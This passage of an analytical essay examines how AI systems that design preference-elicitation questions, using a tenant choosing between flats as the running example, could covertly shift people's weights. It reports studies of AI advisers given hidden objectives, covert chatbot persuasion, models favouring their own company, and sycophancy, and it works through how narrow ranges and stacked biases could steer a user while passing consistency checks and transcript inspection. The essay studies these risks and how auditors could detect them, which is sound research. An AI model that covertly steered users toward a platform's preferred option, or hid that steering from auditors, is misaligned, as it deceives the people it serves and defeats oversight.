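Analysts have always had this kind of influence, but software makes it easier to use. West and colleagues noted in 1999 that research on constructed preferences is particularly relevant to electronic shopping because the design of an electronic environment is easy to change. An analyst who runs a few workshops a year meets too few people to learn which version of a question favours which option. An AI system could ask one tenant about commutes of 5 to 10 km and another about commutes of 5 to 25 km, record the weights each gives, and use the results to choose how to question the next thousand tenants.

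Software that adapts its questions to each person already exists, for a good reason: it can learn someone's preferences from fewer answers. *Preference Construction* (2025) describes such a method for multi-criteria decisions. Methods of this kind assign a probability to each possible set of weights and update the probabilities after every answer. In its simplest form, the rule for picking the next question *q* is

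$$q^* = \arg\max_q \Big( H(w) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid a_q)\big] \Big)$$

where $H$ measures the uncertainty about the weights $w$, and $a_q$ is the answer to question *q*. The rule picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. *Preference Construction* plans further ahead and maximises the total reduction over a series of questions.

A landlord who wanted to let a particular flat *x* could keep the same machinery and change the objective:

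$$q^* = \arg\max_q \; \Pr(x \text{ ranks first after } a_q)$$

The tenant's answers depend partly on the question, so the two rules can lead to different weights however long the interview lasts. If she had fixed weights and reported them equally well whatever the question, enough questions of either kind would lead to the same weights, and the change would gain the landlord little.

Adaptive questioning can also go wrong when its designers mean well. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports simulations in which unstable preferences, variable answers and errors in the assumed model affected how well active learning worked. Suppose the tenant's first answer about the commute is much too high. A system that treats this answer as reliable may use its remaining questions on the shops, where it is less certain, and never ask about the commute again.

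Language models can now write the list of criteria too. *CritLens* (2026) reviews methods in which they produce the hierarchy of criteria and the pairwise comparisons that experts used to supply. In one agricultural application, a language model's assessments correlated at 0.99 with those of experts. The paper criticizes such work for assuming that the generated decision model is good enough to use directly. In its own tool, people fill gaps in the list and remove criteria that the language model has made up.

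### A different exchange rate without a false question

Suppose a letting platform earns more from the 1,200-euro flat than from the 900-euro one. The tenant's price is still 45 euros per kilometre, but the platform's AI system asks her about a cut from 10 km to 5 km instead of the full cut from 15 km to 5 km. The smaller cut should get 25 points.

She answers 37.5, having made only half of the required adjustment, slightly less than the 62% that Fischer found with swing weighting. Each point is worth 9 euros of rent, so the 5 km are apparently worth 337.50 euros to her, or 67.50 euros per kilometre. The 1,200-euro flat is now rated 60 euros better than the 900-euro one, instead of 75 euros worse.

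The question contains no false statement. The system asked what a particular change was worth, and the tenant answered sincerely. The 900-euro flat is 12 km from work, but the system never claimed that every flat was within 10 km. A platform that earned more from the cheaper flat could have asked about a wider range.

| Commute range in the question | Correct score | Score after half the adjustment | Implied exchange rate | Result |
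|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 km | 25 | 37.5 | 67.50 euros per km | 1,200-euro flat ahead by 60 |
| 5 to 15 km | 50 | 50 | 45 euros per km | 900-euro flat ahead by 75 |
| 5 to 25 km | 100 | 75 | 33.75 euros per km | 900-euro flat ahead by 142.50 |

The exact figures assume she has a range of 5 to 15 km in mind, but the direction of the shift depends only on her adjusting too little.

Two weaker effects could also reverse the choice together when neither would alone. If she makes 80% of the adjustment, a kilometre is valued at 54 euros and the cheaper flat stays ahead by 21 euros. If dividing the commute into parts raises its total score by a tenth, a kilometre is valued at 49.50 euros and the cheaper flat leads by 48 euros. If both happen and the effects multiply, a kilometre is valued at 59.40 euros and the more expensive flat wins by 11.40 euros. The effects might instead partly cancel.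 Lahtinen and colleagues arranged questions so that biases would offset one another, and someone with the opposite aim could use the same knowledge to make the biases accumulate.

### Shopping agents and simulated investors

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether an AI system that designs weighting questions shifts people's weights. The closest evidence is more than twenty years old and comes from research on shopping.

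In a controlled experiment published in 2003, people shopped with an electronic recommendation agent, a program that suggests products according to certain attributes. The researchers varied which attributes the agent included. All else being equal, the included attributes counted for more in people's purchases. The effect could persist in later choices made without an agent.

An agent that included rent and commuting but left out the shops might therefore lead the tenant to ignore them too, even when she later looked at flats by herself. She might assume the agent had included whatever mattered most. Or the agent might have reminded her of something she really cared about, in which case some of the change would be an improvement.

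The experiment measured purchases, so the effect was not confined to how people fill in a form. But the results can't be used to estimate how far an exchange rate would move, because people's choices showed that an attribute had become more prominent but didn't yield a normalised weight for it. The agent also didn't adapt its design to favour one product.

Current systems come closer to designing the questions themselves, but their developers have not tested whether this shifts people's weights. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a system in which a language model interviews people about their preferences, choosing questions adaptively and starting from assumptions based on knowledge of the subject. In simulated decisions about investment portfolios, it produced better early recommendations than previous methods.

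Tiwari measured success by regret, which is how much worse a recommendation is than the best available option for that user. Calculating regret requires knowing the user's preferences. Simulated investors are useful for this, but if the experimenter fixes their preferences in advance, the system's questions can't change them. Such a test can show how quickly a system finds weights, but not whether the system created some of them.

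### An adviser with a hidden objective

More is known about AI systems that give advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an adviser pursues a goal hidden from its user. A later version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three advisers, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person faced three hypothetical situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Every situation had four options, one designed to be the best and three to be harmful. In the financial situations, one harmful option looked like a scam, another went over the budget, and the third had a low initial price but an expensive subscription.

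The neutral adviser had instructions to benefit the user. The second had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the best option. The third had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. People rated the four options, talked to their adviser for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

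| Result | Neutral adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Financial: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
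| Emotional: called the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The abstract of the 2025 version gives the first two figures in the top row as 35.8% and 62.3%, which is still a large gap. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the PNAS version reports that advisers with hidden objectives multiplied the odds of people preferring an inferior option by 5 to 8. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

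Most people still called these advisers helpful, though some were suspicious. In the financial decisions, 13.2% of people with the second adviser and 28.9% of people with the third mentioned possible ulterior motives without prompting. Nobody with the neutral adviser did.

Sabour and colleagues measured preferences among options, not weights. Someone who came to prefer the tracker with the subscription may have started to care more about the initial price, which would be a change in weights, or may have believed something untrue about the subscription. The third adviser made up information in 3.9% of its financial messages. The advisers could also argue for an option, whereas a system that only asks questions has to work indirectly, so the percentages are a poor guide to how far such a system could shift weights. People were also acting on the needs of an imaginary user, which may have made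 it easier to change their minds.

The list of tactics added little, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people. This is true of their experiment, but besides its hidden objective, the second adviser had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities. All three advisers also had the user's personality test results. The experiment therefore can't show how much personalisation contributed, although personalisation is a large part of what an AI system would add to elicitation.

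### Steering that nobody intended

An AI system might favour an option even if nobody gave it a reason to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own values influence its answers against the user's wishes. They use "values" to mean consistent preferences inferred from what a model states or how it behaves.

In one of their tests, a user had an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of a better-paid but duller one at another. The user asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with short summaries. Anthropic's models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's showed a slight bias against their own company.

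According to one of the papers, employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, an argument that makes a dull job offer look less bad. Claude Fable 5 cited the paper in 50% of answers when Anthropic had made the offer, but in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. Its summaries of the paper also favoured leaving more when Anthropic had made the offer, with an average score of 60 against 53 on a scale where 100 means a clear case for leaving. An elicitor that opened with such a summary could lower the weight a user gives to interesting work before asking about it. Checking that the cited papers exist would not reveal this influence, because the papers are real.

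When Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to pick one of two leisure activities at random, it tended to pick the one it had rated higher. Across 100 activities, the correlation between its ratings and its choices was 0.82. When the model had a clock it could use to choose randomly, the correlation was still 0.53, partly because it often decided how to interpret the time after seeing it. A coin-flipping tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. An analyst who wants random examples or a random order of questions should therefore use a random number generator rather than ask a language model to choose.

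In the other test, models estimated obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. Many gave higher or lower estimates depending on which would send money to a good cause. The ends of a range can be estimates too. A model that favours short commutes might put the longest realistic commute at 10 km instead of 15. This would have the same effect as in the flat example.

Betley and colleagues created these tasks for their study and note that many of the biases were small. They also tested only the models' answers, not the effect on users. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) provide some evidence about users in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. For the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants first discussed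 the situation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed text that the same models had helped write.

After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire about their values. Those who had talked to a model shifted towards personal concerns, such as achievement, and away from social ones, such as caring for others. The shift relative to the control group was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale derived from six-point ratings, or about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The direction was much the same for all three models. By the next dilemma, which people handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

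These priorities resemble weights because Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating, so one value could gain only at the expense of others. Concern for others lost relative importance mainly because other ratings rose, while its raw ratings hardly fell. But people rated values in general, with no ranges given, so the shift doesn't show how much of one value they would give up for another. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the text, and the extra time may have had some effect.

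The shift faded, but this is only partly reassuring. Someone who gives weights at the end of a conversation does so when the shift is largest, and may sign a lease based on those weights.

A model may also favour whatever the user already prefers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 types of decision, the AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. The users didn't necessarily decide badly, since even a flattering reply can contain something they had overlooked. But people already tend to shift their weights towards the option they prefer, as Simon and colleagues' job seekers did, and an elicitor that mostly raised supporting arguments would probably increase that shift.

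### When models answer the questions

A system can also shift weights by supplying them. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) reports experiments in which language models played different stakeholders in a clinic and gave importance scores. When the models exchanged scores or arguments and revised their answers, the differences between the roles could disappear or reverse. If a hospital used these scores in place of interviews, the weights attributed to patients and managers might agree only because the models had exchanged scores or arguments.

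The wording of instructions can greatly change models' answers. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families two versions of a voting problem. Voters who choose A survive whatever happens, while those who choose B survive only if enough others also choose it. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the wording emphasised the individual's survival and in 68.8% when it emphasised everyone's.

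The share choosing B rose from 0% to 100% for the Mistral models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's. The two versions are not quite logically equivalent, although Wang and Zhang describe them that way. The first states that anyone who chooses A will survive, while in the second the model must infer this for the case where A wins. Some of the shift may come from this missing information rather than from emphasis. The problem also doesn't involve weights. Still, a developer who rewrites a system's instructions can't assume that the system will keep choosing the same ranges and examples.

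The tenant might hand the whole task to an AI agent, which would answer another company's questions for her. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested models with a game in which players pay to uncover the values of prizes before choosing a basket. The researchers could set an option as the default, suggest it or highlight it. According to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, these nudges influenced the models much more than people. An agent might therefore save the tenant time but be easier to influence than she is.

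### Predicting who will be swayed

To steer each tenant differently, a system would need to predict how that tenant responds to a question. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested how well language models can do this. A chatbot gave 1,648 people six standard decision problems. Some tested framing, including one that described the same distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. Others tested status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the existing option.

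Before the decision, the chatbot asked about preferences in another area, such as music. One group answered yes-or-no questions. The other compared musicians described only in relation to one another, such as a third musician who performed as often as the second but earned half as much as the first. The harder conversation increased mental effort and strengthened the biases in some of the problems. An elicitor could therefore make people easier to influence by asking tiring questions first, and a long questionnaire could have the same effect by accident.

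Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each person's demographic details and the earlier conversation, and asked the models to predict that person's decision. Including the conversation made predictions significantly more accurate in several problems, and models in the GPT-4 family predicted decisions more accurately than GPT-5. The predictions reproduced the overall pattern of biases, including the effect of the harder conversation.

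A model can predict a group's overall pattern much more easily than it can predict which people will show it. If 60% of a group choose the default option, a model can match that figure and still be wrong about many individuals. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes what can happen when a model lacks the relevant information. Even with an interview to draw on, the model followed its own tendencies, predicting strict procedure, harmony with friends and solutions that met every obligation, where the people had often chosen something more practical. Such a model might predict that the tenant will give the commute more weight for her partner's sake when she only cares about the rent.

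This limits steering that depends on a detailed model of the individual. It does little to prevent the steering in the flat example, because people so commonly adjust too little to ranges that a single narrow range would push most of them in the same direction. A system could also learn from the tenant's own answers. If it asked her about two commute ranges and her score hardly changed, it would have measured her range sensitivity directly rather than predicted it.

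### When influence is acceptable

Some influence is unavoidable, so the argument is about which kinds are acceptable. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) defend changing how people express a preference as long as the preference itself stays the same. Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between two examples of behaviour, using a method that assumes people choose according to some rule. The researchers tried to get people to follow that rule rather than look for one that better described how they already chose.

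Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle collecting points in a simple game. According to one rule, people prefer the clip in which the vehicle earns more points. According to another, they prefer the clip with better decisions, even if the vehicle earns less in it. Showing people the relevant numbers, or training them to apply a rule, brought their choices close to whichever rule the researchers had picked. Changing only the wording of the question also moved choices toward that rule, but the effect was significant only in some cases. The value of everything in the game stayed the same throughout.

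The same defence would cover an analyst who trains the tenant to pay attention to ranges, so that her scores mean what the additive model assumes. But the defence requires that she already have an underlying preference, which the elicitor can leave unchanged. If she has never decided what a kilometre is worth to her, changing how she expresses her preference may be the same as changing the preference.

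Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also hold that people partly construct their preferences, which makes elicitation an intervention. They want developers to control how AI systems influence people's values over time, instead of treating current preferences as a fixed target. They think a person's values should develop in a coherent, well-informed way that the person endorses on reflection. They also think the process should protect people against manipulation and leave them better able to act when they are uncertain.

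The narrow commute range passes the coherence test, since 67.50 euros fits the tenant's answers. It fails the endorsement test if she rejects that price when she sees it. But endorsement is a weaker safeguard for people with unsettled values, who need it most. If the tenant would accept any price from 35 to 70 euros on reflection, she would endorse both her original price and the one the platform led her to.

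Kanwal and Tran also point out that societies shape some preferences on purpose. Moral education is meant to change what people want, and public health campaigns treat the desire to smoke as a product of addiction and misinformation. A letting system that raised the weight of commuting to reduce traffic would be hard to justify in this way, because a tenant who prefers a low rent is neither addicted nor misinformed.

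Others emphasize openness more. Sabour and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which relies on open argument, from manipulation, which serves a hidden aim. Betley and colleagues ask whether a user who takes a model's statements at face value would be misled. A system that told the tenant its aim was to reduce traffic, and let her change the range, would largely address both concerns.

These positions differ most on help that the tenant doesn't know she is getting. Suppose a system has found that people typically make half the required adjustment. When she gives 37.5 points to a cut from 10 km to 5 km, it quietly records 25, which produces the correct exchange rate of 45 euros per kilometre. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' distinction seems to permit this, since the correction doesn't change her preference. A standard based on openness would require the system to tell her. There is also a practical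 reason to tell tenants about the correction. Another tenant might adjust fully and say 25 in the first place. The same correction would cut her score to about 17 and her price for a kilometre to 30 euros, and only she could point out the mistake.

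## Whether the shift would be noticed

The letting platform's narrow commute range raised the price the tenant put on a kilometre of commuting from 45 to 67.50 euros. She might notice that something was wrong, or her answers might contradict one another. If neither happened, an outsider could inspect the questions, or randomly assign different questions to different people and compare their weights.

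### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence on what people notice comes from a field experiment on political views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and, after at least four weeks of ordinary use, randomly divided 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota into three groups.

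For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do this once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

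The table shows the effects in standard deviations, except in the second row.

| Effect | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude moved towards the side argued | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Support for a $1,500 monthly payment moved towards that side | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Users rated it as "trying to persuade" them | 0.128 | 1.55 |
| Users rated it as biased | 0.120 | 1.28 |

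The covert effect on attitudes is barely distinguishable from zero, partly because few conversations mentioned basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings, the assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned. Low exposure explains only part of the result, because adjusting for the share of people who received the arguments raises the effect only to 0.068.

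Users noticed the shift only a little. Those with the covert version rated it 0.128 points more persuasive, on a five-point scale, than users of the ordinary version rated theirs. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random user of the covert version would give a higher rating than a random user of the ordinary version about 54% of the time, where 50% means no difference. For the open conversation, the figure is about 86%. Users of the covert version trusted the platform as much as the others did and used it about as often, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

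The covert version mostly persuaded people less and was noticed less than the open one. In both versions, the "trying to persuade" rating rose roughly four times as much as attitudes moved, so the covert version was about as conspicuous relative to its effect. The covert figures are imprecise, but they give little reason to think that secrecy let the assistant change minds without being noticed.

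### From arguments to questions

Exposure is higher in elicitation, because everyone who wants a recommendation from the letting platform has to answer its questions. The tenant expects to be asked about her commute, so the platform doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject or risk making her suspicious by doing so.

An earlier pilot on the same platform is a closer comparison, because Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss a set topic, social media. For half of them, the assistant secretly presented only the case that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and had nearly disappeared after nine weeks. The instructions were also more forceful than in the main experiment,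 so the set topic may not explain the whole difference. The published results cover attitudes, not whether people noticed the slant.

Unlike both versions, a weighting question contains no argument. The tenant has no claim to disagree with, so she might be even less likely to feel that someone is trying to persuade her. But the arguments were presumably what changed people's minds about social media, so 0.17 is not an estimate of how far a question would move a weight.

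Biased autocomplete is more like elicitation, since it influences people without openly arguing with them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about societal issues. These included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the position in the suggestions, and most participants were unaware of the bias or its influence on them.

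Being free to reject a suggestion may make people feel safe. A participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, said, "I didn't feel any pressure as I can always change it." The tenant could say the same about her score because she can answer 25 or 37.5, even though she didn't choose the range.

### Whether she would reject the result

The platform could show the tenant the 67.50 euros and ask whether it looks right. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has changed their answers, suggest that she might accept it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to reverse two of each participant's answers on a paper survey of moral opinions. When participants went over their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite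 of what they had said.

People did better in *Self-delivered misinformation*, where experimenters moved three of each person's marks by an average of more than half the scale's length. Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, but 46 of the 54 never suspected manipulation. When they corrected an answer, they said they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The tenant might likewise change 67.50 back to 45 and blame herself for the mistake. The correction would protect her, but nobody would learn that the question had caused the error.

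The shift would also be harder for the tenant to notice than it was for the participants. They had given a different answer minutes earlier and could have remembered it, but she really did say 37.5 and may never have thought about the price of a kilometre before.

Making the result easier to recognise also has a drawback. Kramer (2007), in *The Effect of Measurement Task Transparency on Preference Construction*, found that novices were more likely to choose the recommendation that best matched their measured preferences when they could easily see what they had stated. Experts showed no such difference. This helps people if the measurement is sound, but if the platform has distorted it, a clear summary might make a novice more willing to follow the distorted weights.

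### Why consistent answers prove little

With some methods, a person's answers can't contradict each other. The standard tradeoff procedure asks *n* − 1 questions to find *n* weights, so some set of weights always fits the answers perfectly. Sun and colleagues could look for contradictions only because they used both the most and the least important criteria as references.

Even with extra questions, steering can leave the answers perfectly consistent. Let *r*, *c* and *s* be the true values of the full moves on rent, the commute and the shops. Suppose the platform's questions make the tenant overvalue the commute by a factor *k* whenever she compares it with something. Multiplying her commute–rent ratio by her shops–commute ratio gives

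$$\frac{kc}{r} \times \frac{s}{kc} = \frac{s}{r}$$

This is exactly the ratio she should give when she compares the shops with rent directly, so her answers pass the check however large *k* is.

With the narrow range, she overvalues the 5 km cut in the commute by half, so *k* is 1.5. She says the cut is worth 0.375 times the full drop in rent, and the change in shops is worth 0.533 times the cut. The product of these ratios is 0.2, which matches her direct comparison of the shops with rent. The checks in AHP and the best-worst method use the same kind of ratio, so they would also fail to detect the steering.

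Real people would not overvalue the commute by exactly the same factor each time, so a few contradictions would appear. But ordinary carelessness also causes contradictions. In Saaty's house-buying example, the family's answers exceeded the suggested limit for inconsistency without anyone steering them. Steered answers can also be orderly, as they were when students priced wine after an arbitrary starting number. The result of a consistency check is therefore weak evidence of whether someone was steered.

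A check works better if it varies whatever might be causing the distortion. If the platform asked about both the narrow and the full commute range, the tenant's two exchange rates would conflict, which would show that the range matters. But the platform also writes the checks, and it could ask ten extra questions that all use the narrow range.

### Reading the questions

Someone reading the transcript of the tenant's session would find little to object to. A distance range of 5 to 10 km, for example, might cover most of the flats on offer. Honest analysts make such choices too, so the reader can't infer a hidden aim from any one of them.

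An inspector looking for manipulative language would find none in the platform's questions. Such language is also a poor measure of influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), cues such as appeals to fear or guilt appeared in 30.3% of replies when researchers explicitly told a model to steer people and in 8.8% when they did not. Some cues were related to changes in belief, but the relationships were mixed. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) compared prompts from existing manipulation-detection systems and found that their results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved.

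*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a conversation reveals that a company has given its assistant a secret goal. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and the airline has told the assistant to promote the voucher. Because models sometimes push the worse option without being told to, the researchers trained software to tell whether a push came from a company's goal.

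The measure of success was how often the software scored a goal-driven reply higher than one written without a goal. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| How the assistant pursued the goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Openly | 95% |
| Hidden, writing like a caring friend | 88% |
| Hidden, writing like a neutral adviser | 61% |
| Hidden, giving only plain facts | 48% |

These figures are for open-source models. For commercial models that were not in the software's training data, the rate for a hidden goal was 53%. Two human annotators classified 50 of the replies with hidden goals and were right 56% and 66% of the time.

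A weighting question is more like a plain statement of facts than a sales pitch, so one transcript of the tenant's interview would probably reveal little. But training the software on a mixture of styles, including hidden goals, raised its success rate on the commercial models from 53% to 84%. Similar training for weighting questions would require examples of interviews that someone had deliberately steered.

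### Comparing sessions

Comparing many transcripts can reveal a shift in recommendations that a single transcript can't. Jiang and colleagues first recorded which option each model recommended when it had no goal, then told it to promote the other one. The hidden goal nearly doubled how often the nine open-source models pushed that other option, from 13.9% of replies to 26.2%, though it was hard to say which individual replies it had caused. The researchers also compared customers whose messages differed by a single sentence, such as one about whether money was tight.

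An auditor could send the letting platform matched pairs of test tenants in the same way. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes audits that use artificial accounts to separate a platform's response to users' attributes from its response to their behaviour.

The auditor can't usually change how much the platform earns from each flat. Egorov and Sonin (2026) address a similar problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, using a theoretical model of an AI adviser that tilts its advice towards what people want to believe. They show that varying people's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently of each other can reveal how strongly the advice responds to the facts, even when nobody can change the facts. Test tenants could likewise vary what they say about their budget, workplace and favourite flat.

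Suppose the platform asks about 5 to 10 km in 80 of 100 sessions where its most profitable flat is near the tenant's work, but in only 20 of 100 where that flat is far away. Each question is defensible on its own, but the pattern needs an explanation. The explanation could be innocent, for example if most of the flats in the first group of sessions are near work.

Comparing tenants reveals only unequal treatment. If most of the profitable flats are near offices, the platform could use the narrow range for everyone. The auditor would then find no difference between tenants and would need an outside comparison, such as a questionnaire written before anyone knew which flats were profitable.

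### Replaying sessions

Another approach is to feed recorded answers back into the system, with and without the commercial goal, and see whether it asks different questions. Velez and colleagues used replays to develop their covert instructions. In a final test on 100 opening messages, the assistant raised basic income in 30% of conversations when told to argue for it and in 23% when told to argue against it. The gap was wider in the first week of real use, when 29% of users whose assistant was told to argue for basic income saw it mentioned, compared with 16% of those whose assistant was told to argue against it. Short replays can therefore miss some of what happens in longer conversations.

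Interviews that adapt to the user's answers are harder to replay. The tenant gave the score of 37.5 in response to a question about 5 to 10 km. If the system asks about 5 to 15 km when the goal is removed, the recording contains no answer to that question, and an auditor can't faithfully replay the rest of the session. The auditor can still test which question the system asks next after a given history, but has to repeat the test many times because language models often respond differently to the same input.

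Removing the goal also requires access to the system's instructions, which outsiders rarely have. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could instead send a chatbot the same prompts over time and watch for changes. This would catch a platform that started steering after the audits began, but not one that had always done it. Jiang and colleagues propose that hosting platforms require companies to register their commercial goals, so an auditor would at least know which flats to look at.

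### How many people a randomised comparison needs

An auditor can see by inspection that people received different questions, but not whether the questions changed their weights. To find out, the auditor could randomly give half of a sample the platform's questions and the other half a fixed set, then compare the average weights. The fixed set isn't neutral either, so a difference would show only that the choice of questions mattered.

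The size of sample needed depends on the size of the shift and on how much people's weights vary. In the tradeoff experiment by Sun and colleagues, changing the reference criterion moved the average weight of the most important criterion by 0.04. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.015 to 0.065, which is 0.025 on either side. Dividing 0.025 by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.0128. With 336 answers in each condition, the standard deviation between people is then

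$$\sigma = \frac{0.0128}{\sqrt{2/336}} \approx 0.165$$

The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.165^2}{0.04^2} \approx 267$$

This is about 270 per group, or 540 people in total. Halving the shift quadruples the number.

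| Shift in average weight | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 67 |
| 0.04 | 270 |
| 0.02 | 1,070 |
| 0.01 | 4,270 |

The auditor has to convert all the weights to the same ranges before comparing them. The steered tenant's scores of 100, 37.5 and 20 give the commute a weight of 0.238, which is lower than her original 0.294, even though she now appears to value a kilometre more. Converted to the full range of 5 to 15 km, the commute's weight is 0.385, and the rent weight has fallen from 0.588 to 0.513. If the platform's questions affected everyone this much, about 75 people per group would be enough to detect the change in the rent weight.

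Measuring people's weights beforehand could reduce the sample further. By the same formula, detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would take about 13,600 people per group. Velez and colleagues found a shift of that size with 2,566 people in total, partly because they adjusted for six earlier measurements of each person's view, which made their estimate roughly twice as precise. If earlier and later weights correlate at ρ, the adjustment multiplies the sample needed by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 would cut 270 people to about 50, but a correlation of 0.4 would only cut it to about 225. Asking for weights twice could also influence the second set, since people sometimes reuse a weight they have already constructed.

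If the platform raised the commute's weight for half its tenants and lowered it for the rest, the shifts might cancel out and leave the average unchanged. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each person's attitude in the direction the assistant had argued. An auditor who knew which flat the platform favoured for each tenant could do the same with weights.

### Why one session cannot reveal a small shift

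A shift of 0.04 is about a quarter of the standard deviation between people. Suppose someone knew the average weights for the platform's questions and for the fixed set, saw one tenant's rent weight, and had to guess which questions she had answered. If weights are roughly normally distributed, the best possible guess would be right about 55% of the time. A rent weight of 0.55 could come from a tenant whose weight would otherwise have been 0.59, or from one who cares a little less about rent.

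The tenant could answer a second, unsteered set of questions, but people's weights also change when the questions stay the same. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) asked 220 people in Germany for swing weights on nine aspects of health, then asked again two weeks later. Only 42% ranked the same aspect first both times. Agreement between each person's two sets of weights was poor for five aspects and moderate for the other four. But the average health values calculated from the answers hardly changed. Many participants were patients whose health may have changed between the two sessions, so a tenant's weights could be steadier.

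*Combining multicriteria decision analysis, ethics and health technology assessment* reports that a small panel evaluating growth hormone treatment was more consistent. About half of its 120 weights were identical in a retest, while 39% moved by one point on a five-point scale and 10% by two. Panelists gave their first weights in a meeting and their second individually online, so the change of setting may have caused some of the movement.

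If a tenant's repeated weights had a correlation of 0.4, near the boundary between poor and moderate agreement in the German study, the change between two sessions would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. Neither a shift of 0.04 nor the drop of 0.075 in her rent weight caused by the narrow range could be distinguished from that variation. Detecting a shift of 0.04 in one tenant would take about 160 interviews with each set of questions, and she would start to remember her earlier answers long before the last interview.

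With a little over 1,000 tenants answering each version of its questions, the platform could detect an average shift of 0.02 that no tenant could find in their own answers.

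## Measuring how far two sets of weights differ

An auditor who gives half of a sample the letting platform's questions and the other half a fixed set gets two sets of weights. The difference between them is called the weight divergence. The term also covers differences between two people's weights, or between the weights one person gives under two methods. People may give different weights because they want different things, but they may also have faced different ranges, believed different things about the options or answered different kinds of question. The auditor can deal with ranges and beliefs before measuring anything.

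### The same criteria and ranges

Suppose two tenants weight the same three criteria, but one tenant's form covers commutes of 5 to 15 km and the other's covers 5 to 10 km.

| | Rent | Commute | Shops | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenant, 5 to 15 km | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0.118 | 45 euros per km |
| Second tenant, 5 to 10 km | 0.690 | 0.172 | 0.138 | 45 euros per km |
| Second tenant, converted to 5 to 15 km | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0.118 | 45 euros per km |

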